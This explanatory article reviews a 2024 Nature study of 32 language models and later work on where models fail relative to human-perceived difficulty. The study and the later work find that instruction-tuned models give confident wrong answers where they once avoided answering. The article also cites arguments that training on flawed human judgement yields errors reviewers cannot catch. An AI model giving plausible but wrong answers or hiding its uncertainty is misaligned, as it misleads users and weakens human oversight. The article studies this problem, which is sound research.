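# Human judgements of task difficulty as a guide to where language models fail

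## Thirty-two language models compared with human expectations of difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own) on five sets of tasks and compared the results with how hard people expected each task to be. The study appeared in *Nature* in September 2024 and covers models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience collaboration released between 2020 and 2023. It addresses two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether models get fewer tasks right as the tasks become harder for people, which they mostly do. The second is whether models have an error-free region, a range of easy tasks in which they make practically no mistakes. The study found such a region in only one case.

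### Models, tasks and scoring

The ten GPT models range from the four GPT-3 models of 2020, which have between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to two versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. Meta's ten LLaMA models are four from the first generation, three from LLaMA-2, and the chat versions of those three. The other twelve models come from BLOOM, an open project of many academic researchers. They cover six sizes from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each with an original version and one called BLOOMz, which the developers tuned to follow instructions.

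This selection makes it possible to separate two changes that usually happen together. Scaling up means making a model larger and training it with more data and computation. Shaping up means adjusting a trained model with instructions, human feedback or output filters so that it follows requests. Each BLOOM model shares its initial training with its BLOOMz version, as does each LLaMA-2 model with its chat version, so a difference within a pair comes from shaping up. No such pair exists for GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

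The five benchmarks range from puzzles to tasks resembling office work. For each, the authors looked for a difficulty proxy, a measurable feature of an item that stands in for how hard people find it.

| Benchmark | Items | Difficulty proxy | Sample item | Calibrated difficulty (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35.25 |
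| Anagrams | 1,570 scrambled English words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe" | 18.42 |
| Locality | 2,341 questions about the largest city within some distance of another | Inverse of the city's popularity | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 91.66 |
| Science | 1,000 basic and 544 graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Human difficulty assessments | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37.02 |
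| Transforms | 730 items from 73 kinds of text editing and data formatting | Length of input and output, plus the number of character edits between them | Extract the domain from an email address | 39.49 |

Every model received every item in 15 different wordings. The authors took these from, or modelled them on, textbooks, academic exams, scientific papers and the internet, because they wanted instructions like those people really write. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero, so that differences between a model's answers to the same item come mostly from the wording. The runs produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the authors wrote pattern-matching rules that classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

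Avoidance here means any response that gives no answer, whether it is a refusal, a hedge, an explanation of why the model will not answer, or unrelated text. An ordinary accuracy score counts "I don't know" and a confident wrong number as the same failure, but they are very different for someone who has to act on the output. Much of the study's argument depends on this distinction.

### How study S1 put the five benchmarks on one scale

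Carries in a sum and letters in an anagram are not comparable units, so the researchers needed a common scale. They built it from a survey, called study S1, in which paid participants, mostly non-experts, attempted tasks and judged how difficult they were. Most benchmarks had several possible proxies for difficulty. For example, human performance on sums depends on the number of digits as well as the number of carries, and anagrams get harder with rare words and thorough scrambling as well as with length. For each of these benchmarks, the researchers kept the proxy that correlated best with what participants expected. The science questions already came with human assessments, which the researchers combined into one measure.

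They then fitted a logistic curve to each benchmark. An item with a raw proxy value of x receives the difficulty 100 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))), where b is the proxy value at which the curve crosses 50 and a sets its steepness. This difficulty is the percentage of average people whom the participants would expect to fail.

The published examples are enough to reconstruct two of these curves. The anagram "efe" (fee) has a difficulty of 18.42, "ngiotuq" (quoting) has 50.42, and the sixteen-letter "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) has 96.78. All three lie on a curve that reaches 50 at about seven letters, with each additional letter multiplying the odds of failure by nearly 1.5. For addition, 24427 + 7120 involves one carry and has a difficulty of 35.25. A sum with three carries has 65.04 and one with nine has 98.67, so the curve reaches 50 at about two carries.

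The addition curve also shows that the scale is crude at the easy end. It gives any sum without a carry a difficulty of about 23. This matches an addition plot in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), a short paper by one of the co-authors, where the difficulty axis starts at 22.8. The value implies that almost a quarter of adults would get 3 + 2 wrong, which few people would expect. A carry-free sum of two fifty-digit numbers receives the same value, although most people would find it much more tedious. The authors urge caution, especially over small differences, because the values are estimates from one sample of people and a curve with only two parameters.

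S1 recorded both human difficulty, which is the share of people who fail an item, and perceived difficulty, which is how hard people expect the item to be before anyone has tried it. The scores from 0 to 100 come from perceived difficulty, which suits a study of whether models fail where users expect them to, but the results do not directly compare model errors with human errors. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, some of whom were on the 2024 team, argue that baselines from a narrow human population can mislead, and propose calibrating items against the world population.

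### Difficulty concordance and why it differs from correlation

For each model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the items by difficulty into 30 bins with equal numbers of items and calculated the share of correct, incorrect and avoidant responses in each bin. From these shares they computed a rank correlation, which measures how consistently accuracy falls as difficulty rises. They also computed difficulty concordance, which measures how closely a model's results fit a pattern of success up to some difficulty level and failure beyond it.

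Two hypothetical models show the difference. The first gets 60% right in the easiest bin and loses one percentage point with each bin after that, ending at 31%. Its rank correlation with difficulty is a perfect −1 because its accuracy falls at every step, but it is not accurate enough to rely on in any bin. The second gets everything right in the first fifteen bins and everything wrong in the other fifteen. Its rank correlation is weaker, about −0.87, because the bins on each side of the drop are tied. Its concordance is perfect, and a user who learned where the drop lies would know exactly when to trust it.

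The authors took the measure from earlier work on general intelligence, where it is called generality. It does not require the curve to have a particular shape. If success follows a falling logistic curve, generality equals the curve's steepest slope. The authors convert a value x into a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100 · x / (x + 1), so a slope of 1 becomes 50, a slope of 3 becomes 75, and the score approaches 100 as the drop becomes vertical. For the science questions, which have four options, they first discount a quarter of the non-avoidant responses as lucky guesses.

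They calculate concordance once for correct answers and once for prudent responses, their term for correct and avoidant responses combined. A model scores higher on the prudent version if it answers easy questions correctly and declines hard ones, and lower if it starts to give wrong answers while questions are still fairly easy.

Concordance does not measure how much a model can do. A model that solves all of the simplest tasks and no others scores well. Concordance can also fall when models improve. If one model gets 80% of easy items and 10% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 85% and 60%, the successor is better on both but has lower concordance, because its accuracy drops less from easy items to hard ones.

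### Accuracy falls with difficulty, but easy items stay insecure

Correctness fell noticeably in all the models as difficulty rose, and the difficulty proxies correlated strongly with correctness except for BLOOM on addition. The authors take this to mean that people can form approximate expectations of how a model will do on an item within a given kind of task. They add that these expectations are useful when a model's own confidence is unavailable, or when training on human feedback has made that confidence poorly calibrated.

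The models made errors even at the lowest levels of difficulty. These were most visible for the GPT models on anagrams, the LLaMA models on science, and both families on locality and transforms. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the simplest level of any benchmark. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was GPT-4 on science, where results were almost perfect from the easiest questions to those of medium difficulty.

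That exception does not fit well with the study's summary claim that the latest models of all three families fail to secure any reliable operating area. The science questions are arguably closer than anagrams to what people ask chatbots, so the exception is not negligible. Still, one reliable region across five benchmarks does not help users much if they cannot tell in advance whether their task falls within it.

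In locality, all three questions that the authors print have difficulties above 90, and they acknowledge that the values are high for some benchmarks because the general population cannot solve many of the questions. A model that gets a middling locality question wrong is therefore not failing at something people find easy. Anagrams give a cleaner test, since short ones are simple for most people and checking an answer takes a moment. The easiest of the 30 anagram bins holds only about 52 words, though every model received each of them in 15 wordings.

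Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between people's expectations of difficulty and models' errors might diminish over time, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study. It did not diminish between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on these five benchmarks. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, one of the study's co-authors, says in the press release that improving only on difficult tasks makes the mismatch worse, because people who see a model succeed at something hard will expect it to manage what is easy.

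### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Avoidance changes most between the raw models and the shaped-up ones. Among the GPT models, it dropped sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model from 2022. It rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. Correct answers replaced some of the avoidant responses, but wrong answers replaced many of them, and the overall share of incorrect responses grew markedly. The LLaMA models show the same shift, but less strongly.

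To find out how much size was responsible, the authors plotted the responses of the LLaMA, BLOOM and four raw GPT-3 models against the computation used to train each one. They left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published the figures. At a given scale, shaped-up models avoided questions far less often than raw models and gave far more wrong answers. More computation raised the share of correct answers but did not lower the share of incorrect ones, which rose considerably among raw models.

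The paper also reports what proportion of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers rather than avoidant ones. Its term for this proportion is ultracrepidarianism, after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The proportion increased strongly with scale, so when a larger model did not give the right answer, it was more likely than a smaller one to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question.

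This would matter less if the models had declined to answer the hardest questions, as people tend to, but they mostly did not. Avoidance correlated with difficulty in only a few cases, and weakly, as with the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept rising. There was therefore no safe region among the hardest questions either, since the models did not reliably decline them. In a second survey, S2, people often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions as correct.

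*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), a separate study of abstention, reports broadly similar results. Two versions of GPT-4 abstained well on questions about simple named entities. But all the models did poorly on a benchmark that requires more complex reasoning, and on another built from material under-represented in training data.

### The wording of the question

Zhou and colleagues open with a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =". If such cases were common, a few bad wordings might cause some of the errors on easy items, and a careful user could avoid them.

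The authors measure this with an indicator, prompting stability. They take a response that was correct, draw another wording of the same item at random, and estimate the probability that the response is correct again. They do the same for responses that were not correct, and average the two probabilities. The average lies between 0.5 and 1, and they rescale it to run from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means that success with one wording doesn't help the user predict success with another, and 100 means that changing the wording never changes whether the response is correct.

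Shaped-up models were clearly less sensitive to prompt wording. Raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to it, even on a task as unambiguous as addition, and on easy items the raw models showed some ability only when the prompt was carefully worded. Difficulty had little effect on sensitivity. The shaped-up models still had "pockets of variability" at various levels of difficulty.

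Accuracy averaged over all 15 wordings declines with difficulty, but some individual wordings depart from that pattern and do comparatively well on hard items. Users naturally tune prompts on difficult cases, so they may settle on a wording that produces more errors on simple ones, which they are unlikely to go back and check.

Later work on other models also finds improvement, but continued sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long step-by-step reasoning. Larger models answered paraphrased questions more consistently, and reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but answers remained considerably unstable even with reasoning. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score still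 fell by 18.3% under subtle variations of the prompts. Neither paper breaks these results down by human difficulty, so they extend the finding about wording but do not show whether models have become more reliable on easy items.

### Whether "less reliable" is the right description

The title of the 2024 study says that language models *become less reliable*, while its own data show them becoming more accurate and more stable. Both can be true because the study defines reliability as having errors that follow a pattern people can understand and adjust to. In the study's example, early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. A later model's ability to add fifty-digit numbers encourages people to rely on it, and then a mistake in a four-digit sum can do damage.

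By that definition, the evidence is weaker in some places than the title suggests. The drop in concordance for correct answers does not show that models got worse on easy items, because gains on harder items are enough to flatten the curve. GPT-4 showed no clear improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo on easy items but real gains on harder ones. Someone who switched to GPT-4 would have received more correct answers overall and, as far as these results show, about as many on easy items.

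The figures for prudence depend on what counts as avoidance. Much of the raw models' output could not be read as an answer, and the scoring counts it as prudent, though it is hard to see this as caution. The authors report that shaped-up models replaced some of this meaningless output with real admissions of not knowing, which they welcome, but the pattern was inconsistent and did not make up for the general decline. Their way of counting still has some merit, because users can recognize gibberish as a failure at once, unlike a plausible but wrong city.

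The error rate also depends on whether avoidant responses are included in the denominator. In an invented example, a raw model gives 10 correct, 70 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses out of 100, while a shaped-up model gives 55, 5 and 40. Incorrect responses double, and prudence falls from 80% to 60%. But the share of non-avoidant responses that are wrong falls from two thirds to about 42%. A person who reads every output and discards the avoidant ones is better off with the shaped-up model, but that model does more harm in a system that passes every answer on unchecked.

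So the title is defensible as a description of how model errors relate to human expectations, but misleading if readers take it to mean that newer models make more mistakes on the same easy questions. The phrase "increasingly unreliable" in the press release omits this distinction, although the release also includes Yael Moros-Daval's more exact statement that accuracy is lower on tasks people find hard and below 100% even on simple ones.

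### The authors' explanations and the study's limits

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pattern results from developers' aims. Larger training sets tend to contain more difficult examples, and developers may give extra weight to authoritative sources, which are often sophisticated. Those examples could dominate the training objective and leave simpler ones with less influence. Benchmark scores rise with each additional correct answer, whether the question is easy or hard. Shaping up has usually penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain, so a wrong answer that looks helpful may score better than an honest refusal.

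The explanation for avoidance has fairly direct support, since avoidance drops between the raw and shaped-up versions of the same model. The explanation for easy items is more speculative. The authors did not train any models on different mixtures of easy and hard examples, and the results would look the same if errors on easy items had a different cause, such as how models break words into chunks of letters. They offer both explanations as possibilities, and they think the outcome could change if developers collected large datasets of human difficulty judgements and built concordance into the training objective.

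The paper acknowledges three limits. The participants were mostly non-experts, which raises the difficulty values on specialised questions. The prompt wordings came from real sources, but nobody knows how often users type each one. The study also left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which may behave differently. For example, a calculator would remove most errors in addition.

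Outside commentators focused on the last of these. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), four academics all reacted broadly favourably on the day of publication. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia thought that perhaps the biggest limitation was the absence of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). He also doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, sums or questions about the location of cities, which he described as particularly difficult for them. That objection applies to three of the five benchmarks, but not to science or transforms.

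Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid complained that the journal had taken more than a year to publish the paper, so the models it tested dated from 2023. He expected the conclusions to apply to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which work much like their predecessors, but not necessarily to o1. When he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, he saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

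Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tested newer models by hand and published dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambles the nineteen letters of "electroluminescence" but then turns "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On the anagram curve above, the first item would have a difficulty of about 99 and the second about 32. In other examples, the o1 models spend from 50 to more than 140 seconds on questions from the hardest 1% of a benchmark, then give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

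The authors acknowledge that these examples are anecdotal. They picked them to illustrate the three problems and give no error rates, so readers can't tell whether o1-preview misses one short anagram in three or one in three hundred. The examples do prove that such failures still occurred in late 2024. This is compatible with Haya Coll's informal test, which suggests that they had become less frequent.

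### What later tests add

No one appears to have published a formal rebuttal or a rerun of the full design on models from 2025 or 2026. Moros-Daval restates the original results and describes a possible remedy, in which a model replies "I don't know" whenever its estimated confidence falls below a threshold. The aim is to choose the threshold based on question difficulty, so that the model either answers simple questions correctly or admits that it doesn't know. Her example uses a LLaMA model on arithmetic, and she describes the work as in progress. Members of the original group have also worked on using profiles of a model's abilities to predict its success, as Cambridge Judge Business School describes in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

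Without a rerun of the comparison, the best indication of whether models released after 2023 still make errors on easy tasks comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. Any apparent error on a simple task may be a mistake in the answer key, so they first checked the benchmarks. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored very highly, gave every sampled question to several leading models, and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures were faults in the questions or the labels.

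The remaining failures were real, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model of January 2025 achieved a perfect score. Most models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, failed to see that "it" means the coffee in a sentence where someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Systematic errors like this are more worrying than occasional ones, and they are hard to predict from how easy the question feels.

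Vendrow and colleagues graded difficulty by benchmark, from single arithmetic operations to high-school mathematics, and did not survey people about individual questions. Their work therefore supports the claim that models still made errors on easy tasks in early 2025, but does not show how those errors relate to perceived difficulty. It is also a reason to treat some of the 2024 figures with caution. A computer can verify the answers to sums, but the science questions and some of the text transformations rely on human labels, and a few wrong labels can make an error-free region appear to contain errors. Wang (2026) likewise argues in *The Unreasonable Benchmark* that routine, easy tasks still often expose weaknesses that the hardest benchmarks miss.

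*PhantomBench* (2026) tested whether models decline to explain concepts that do not exist. In the Qwen 3 family, models generally got better at declining as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version invented far more than the mid-sized ones. The largest Llama 3 model showed the same reversal and in some cases did worse than the smallest in its family. Bigger models in later families have therefore also tended to answer when they should not, although a trick question about an imaginary concept is a different test from a hard question with a real answer.

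Recent work also gives some support to the other half of the 2024 result, that perceived difficulty predicts accuracy on average. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested several AI assistants on questions about the European Union's AI Act, which an annotator had already rated for difficulty. The correctness of the answers declined moderately as rated difficulty increased, but the correctness of their references had almost no correlation with difficulty (a rank correlation of about −0.01). A lawyer who checked sources only on the questions that looked hard would have missed about the same share of bad references as one who checked the same number of questions at random.

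## Whether people notice wrong answers to easy and hard questions

Errors on easy questions would matter less if people caught them, and people should be best at catching errors on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues tested this in study S2, a survey in which participants judged whether language models' outputs were correct. They found that three of the five benchmarks had no level of difficulty at which undetected errors (wrong answers that participants judged correct) were rare enough to call the model safe to use.

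### How study S2 worked

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that finds people to take surveys, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants marked each model output from the five benchmarks as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or chose "unsure".

Comparing these judgements with the researchers' scoring gives a three-by-three grid of true and judged categories, with "unsure" responses kept separate. Most mistakes in the grid are fairly harmless. For example, someone who marks a correct answer as incorrect loses a useful answer but does not act on a false one. The study therefore focuses on incorrect answers that participants marked as correct, and plots how often this happened from the easiest items to the hardest.

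The article's text says where such errors were rare, but gives no percentages or number of participants. Two news reports give figures. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* puts the share of wrong judgements between 10% and 40%. SiliconANGLE's *Even as larger AI models improve, answering more questions leads to more wrong answers* (2024) gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for difficult ones. That split is doubtful, because Engadget presents the same numbers only as a range. It is also unclear from SiliconANGLE's wording whether they are shares of people or of answers. The figures are best read as a rough indication that people missed a sizeable minority of wrong answers.

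### Easy sums and anagrams were the exceptions

The authors looked for a range of easy items on which the model makes few errors and people miss few of them, but found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Outside those two areas, the figure, which covers every level of difficulty, shows too many undetected errors on easy items as well. The abstract's emphasis on errors that participants overlooked on difficult questions could therefore give the mistaken impression that people supervise easy questions well. In the press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, co-author Wout Schellaert says that people "cannot recognise incorrect results at different difficulty levels".

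In another respect the abstract is too pessimistic. Easy sums and many anagrams are exceptions to its claim that the newer models have no areas of low difficulty where either the model makes no errors or people can spot them. The anagrams are more surprising, because the GPT models' failures on simple items were especially clear there. A model that often gets short anagrams wrong can still be reasonably safe to use for them if the reader sees the mistakes straight away.

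A model can also be safe in an area where people check answers badly, if it makes almost no errors there. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions, so they should count as a safe area for that model. The article discusses the S2 results by benchmark and does not single out GPT-4, so its list of safe areas should not be applied to each model separately.

### How model errors and missed errors combine

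The rate of undetected errors is the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the reader accepts every correct answer.

| Per 100 answers | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 |
| Share of wrong answers that the reader misses | 60% | 30% |
| Undetected errors | 6 | 18 |
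| Answers the reader accepts | 96 | 58 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | About 6% | About 31% |

This reader catches a much larger share of the errors on hard questions than on easy ones, but still misses three times as many because the model gets far more hard questions wrong. To miss only 6 errors per 100 hard questions, the reader would have to overlook just one in ten wrong answers.

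When a model declines to answer more questions, people miss fewer wrong answers even if they get no better at spotting them. If the model declined to answer half of the hard questions it now gets wrong, 30 wrong answers would remain and people would miss 9 of them. The shift from avoidant responses to plausible wrong answers therefore leaves readers with more errors to catch.

The article describes its measure as the frequency of non-avoidant cases in which people believe that an incorrect output is correct. Taken literally, this is the combined rate (6% and 18% in the example). The news reports seem to describe the share of wrong answers that people miss (60% and 30%). The combined rate can rise with difficulty simply because the model makes more errors, so a rise would not by itself mean that people check hard answers less well.

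### Checking can be easier than solving

The difficulty scores describe how hard it is to produce an answer, which can be very different from how hard it is to check one. For example, most people would struggle to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but to check a model's answer of "acknowledgements", they only have to confirm that it is a word and uses the right letters.

Everything the reader needs for this check is on the screen, but the check still takes some care. The alternative spelling "acknowledgments" is one letter short, which a reader might miss at a glance. o1-preview turned "myyum" into "mummy", a real word of the right length but with one "m" too many.

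Checking a sum mostly means doing it again. That takes a few seconds for 24427 + 7120, but a reader is very unlikely to notice one wrong digit in the middle of a hundred-digit total without repeating the whole calculation. This may be why the safe range covered only easy additions but extended further for anagrams. The authors say only that verification is generally straightforward for both.

Geography questions can sound simple and still be hard to check. One item is to name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, a town on Spain's Mediterranean coast. Valencia is slightly too far, at about 100 km in a straight line, but it looks like a good answer because it is a big city in the same region. To be sure of any answer, the reader has to measure the distance and rule out every larger city within 98 km.

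Errors in some of the text transformations are hard to notice for another reason. In one task, the model must list a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order. The patient takes three, but the description also names others that he cannot take or that have harmed him, including metformin. A list that wrongly included metformin would look as tidy as the correct one. The evidence is on the screen here too, but finding the error means going back through the whole description, which takes nearly as much reading as writing the list.

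Other items in this benchmark are trivial to check, such as extracting the domain from an email address, so it is less obvious why the benchmark has no safe range at all. The scoring may be part of the reason. Many of these prompts require a particular format, and a participant might accept an answer that has the right content but is marked wrong for its format. Faulty labels, which Vendrow and colleagues found in other benchmarks, would have a similar effect. In both cases, the study would record an undetected error even though the participant's judgement was reasonable.

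### Participants recognised hard questions but still accepted the answers

Zhou and colleagues report that participants could tell which items were very difficult but did not reject answers to them more often. According to the press release, people frequently accepted wrong results on such tasks even though they had the option to say they were not sure. The researchers call this over-reliance.

The reader in the invented example does better on this point than the real participants, rejecting 4 answers in 100 on easy questions and 42 in 100 on hard ones. If a reader instead rejected 20 in 100 at every difficulty, 40 of the 60 wrong answers to hard questions would not be rejected, even if every rejection were justified. If the error rate rises while the rejection rate stays the same, people must eventually accept more wrong answers, unless they use "unsure" much more.

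In the table, an answer that the reader finds acceptable is right about 94% of the time on easy questions but only 69% on hard ones. A careful reader would therefore trust an acceptable-looking answer less when the question is hard.

The participants' behaviour may have been understandable. People don't distrust a calculator because a multiplication is hard for them, and someone who knows no chemistry may reasonably think that a computer knows more. But the participants did not know that these models were less accurate on questions that people find harder. Human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI system, would have helped them. The result suggests that people may not make this assumption once they see a plausible answer, even if they would have made it when predicting whether the model would succeed.

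### Confident and lengthy explanations

Part of the reason may be how models present their answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence, the probability they assign to their answers, with readers' confidence in those answers. The wording of an answer need not reflect the model's internal confidence.

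In a news release from UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers describes the calibration gap, which is the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. For example, if a model assigns an average probability of 70% to a set of answers and 70% are right, its confidence is well calibrated. If people who read those answers believe 90% are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

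The discrimination gap is the difference between how well a model and its readers can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One measure of this ability is how often confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. To use invented numbers again, a model's internal confidence might score 75% and its readers' confidence 60%.

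Telling people who supervise a model to trust it less could correct their average confidence, but they would then reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. To catch more errors without losing right answers, they need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, Steyvers and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the models' own, and people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

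The length effect could plausibly explain why people missed wrong answers in S2, but S2 did not test this. It did not vary the length of explanations, and some of its prompts asked the model to give none. The remedy of matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative about whether its answers are correct.

In comments for Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner suggested that an interface could display a notice about the likely quality of a response, without any change to the model. He pointed out that something similar already happened with questions about elections.

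Experts also have trouble with excess text. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports work with experts to classify errors in answers to questions about scholarly papers. Some incorrect answers contained background or speculation barely related to the question, which obscured the central error and made the answers harder to verify. The finding is qualitative and gives no rate of missed errors. But together with the experiments on explanation length, it suggests that extra text can both make readers more confident and hide the mistake.

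### Experts, tools and ordinary users

The participants' lack of expertise probably matters more for S2 than for the difficulty ratings. Sampling the general public is a sensible way to estimate what most people find hard, but a hospital would not ask people without medical training to check a list of drugs.

Access to tools would change some results more than others. People could easily check a sum with a calculator, and they could check most of the geography answers with a map that gives population figures. Neither tool would help much with the graduate-level science questions, which Zhou and colleagues describe as "Google-proof". Checking those answers takes knowledge of the field, and a search may just lead a layperson to more material they cannot assess.

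Expertise should reduce the share of errors that people miss, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a specialist missed 15% rather than 30% of the wrong answers to the hard questions in the table, they would still miss 9 errors in 100 answers, more than the 6 missed on easy questions. Specialists also tend to ask harder questions. A chemist who wants help with a reaction outside their own area may be in much the same position as an S2 participant reading about adamantane.

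The survey setting could bias the results in either direction. Participants had little at stake, so people about to act on an answer might check it more carefully than they did. But participants had instructions to judge every output, while an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for a quick fact may not consider whether the answer is wrong.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the person or program that judges answers as a separate measuring instrument with its own errors, and warns against mistaking a change of raters for a change in the system's reliability. It also argues that some failures are more severe than others. By that standard, the undetected-error rate is incomplete, because it gives "mummy" for "yummy" the same weight as a wrong drug on a patient's list.

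The authors conclude that relying on human oversight is a hazard, especially where the truth is critical. Given these points, the S2 survey is good evidence for this when laypeople check answers on subjects they do not know, but much weaker evidence when specialists have reference works and enough time. Experiments with such specialists would be needed to find out how much less often they miss wrong answers.

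### Whether stronger models make checking harder

Without a repeat of S2 on newer models, the closest recent evidence on the general public comes from medicine. University of Oxford (2026) describes the largest user study so far of language models that help the public make medical decisions. The study found that although the models now excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge, they pose risks to people seeking advice because they tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. This supports the view that a model's test scores are a poor guide to how well people fare with its help, but the study did not measure how many wrong answers people notice.

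A better model reduces undetected errors only if its remaining errors do not become correspondingly harder to spot. On the hard questions in the table, if wrong answers fell from 60 to 30 but readers missed 60% of them instead of 30%, 18 errors would still go undetected.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect some movement in that direction. It is about AI systems that do research, particularly on tasks where even experts struggle to tell whether the work is right. If developers train a system on human judgements with systematic flaws, it will make mistakes that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. In the table, the reader catches 4 of the 10 wrong answers to easy questions and misses 6. In the extreme case where training on the reader's judgements removed exactly the 4 that the reader catches, the model's error rate would fall from 10% to 6%, but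 the reader would still miss 6 errors, which would now be all of them.

The paper adds that AI errors may not resemble the human errors reviewers are used to, and that reviewers are less likely to notice mistakes when they are under pressure to check a lot of work quickly. These are arguments about future systems rather than experimental results, and the paper accepts that many errors are still relatively easy to catch. Training on verifiable answers, such as sums a computer can check, would also avoid much of the problem.

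Zhou and colleagues propose a training objective that penalises a wrong answer more if people tend to believe it. They also suggest that specialised models in fields such as medicine could decline questions or work alongside a separate AI supervisor. The training proposal requires developers to know which answers are wrong. If they relied only on readers' approval, a convincing error would earn the same reward as a correct answer.

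## Predicting a chatbot's success on school mathematics

People take difficulty into account when they predict a chatbot's success without seeing its answer, even though participants in study S2 did not reject answers to hard questions more often. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect ChatGPT to do worse on school mathematics problems that other people find hard, although its accuracy on those problems was almost unrelated to human difficulty. They call this expectation human projection and argue that it leads people to use AI where a person would do better and to avoid it where AI would do better.

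### People and ChatGPT on the same 414 problems

The problems come from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), a test for pupils. Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, 29% from fourth grade, 58% from eighth grade and 13% from high school. They left out problems that relied on pictures or charts, because ChatGPT could not process images when they tested it in August 2023. Many of the problems were not online and came directly from the organisation that runs the test, so they are unlikely to have been in ChatGPT's training data.

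To measure how hard the problems are for humans, the researchers gave them to adults on Prolific, who earned five cents for each correct answer. A problem's difficulty is the share of people who got it wrong, and each problem received about 41 answers on average. The problems appeared as screenshots, so participants could not easily paste them into a search engine or ChatGPT itself.

ChatGPT 3.5 received each problem once and got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to about 21% on the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. It did worse than people on the easy problems and far better on the hard ones.

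ChatGPT's accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each additional point of difficulty for humans, with a standard error of the same size, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell with difficulty, but they used other tasks and perceived rather than measured difficulty.

Some chatbots of the time showed a clearer link between difficulty and accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4 and Bard, Google's 2023 chatbot, on the same problems. GPT-4 got nearly all the easy ones right, and its accuracy declined only weakly as difficulty rose. Bard's accuracy fell clearly, by about 0.3 points per point of difficulty, but difficulty explained only about 2% of the variation in its results.

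### Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle where people do

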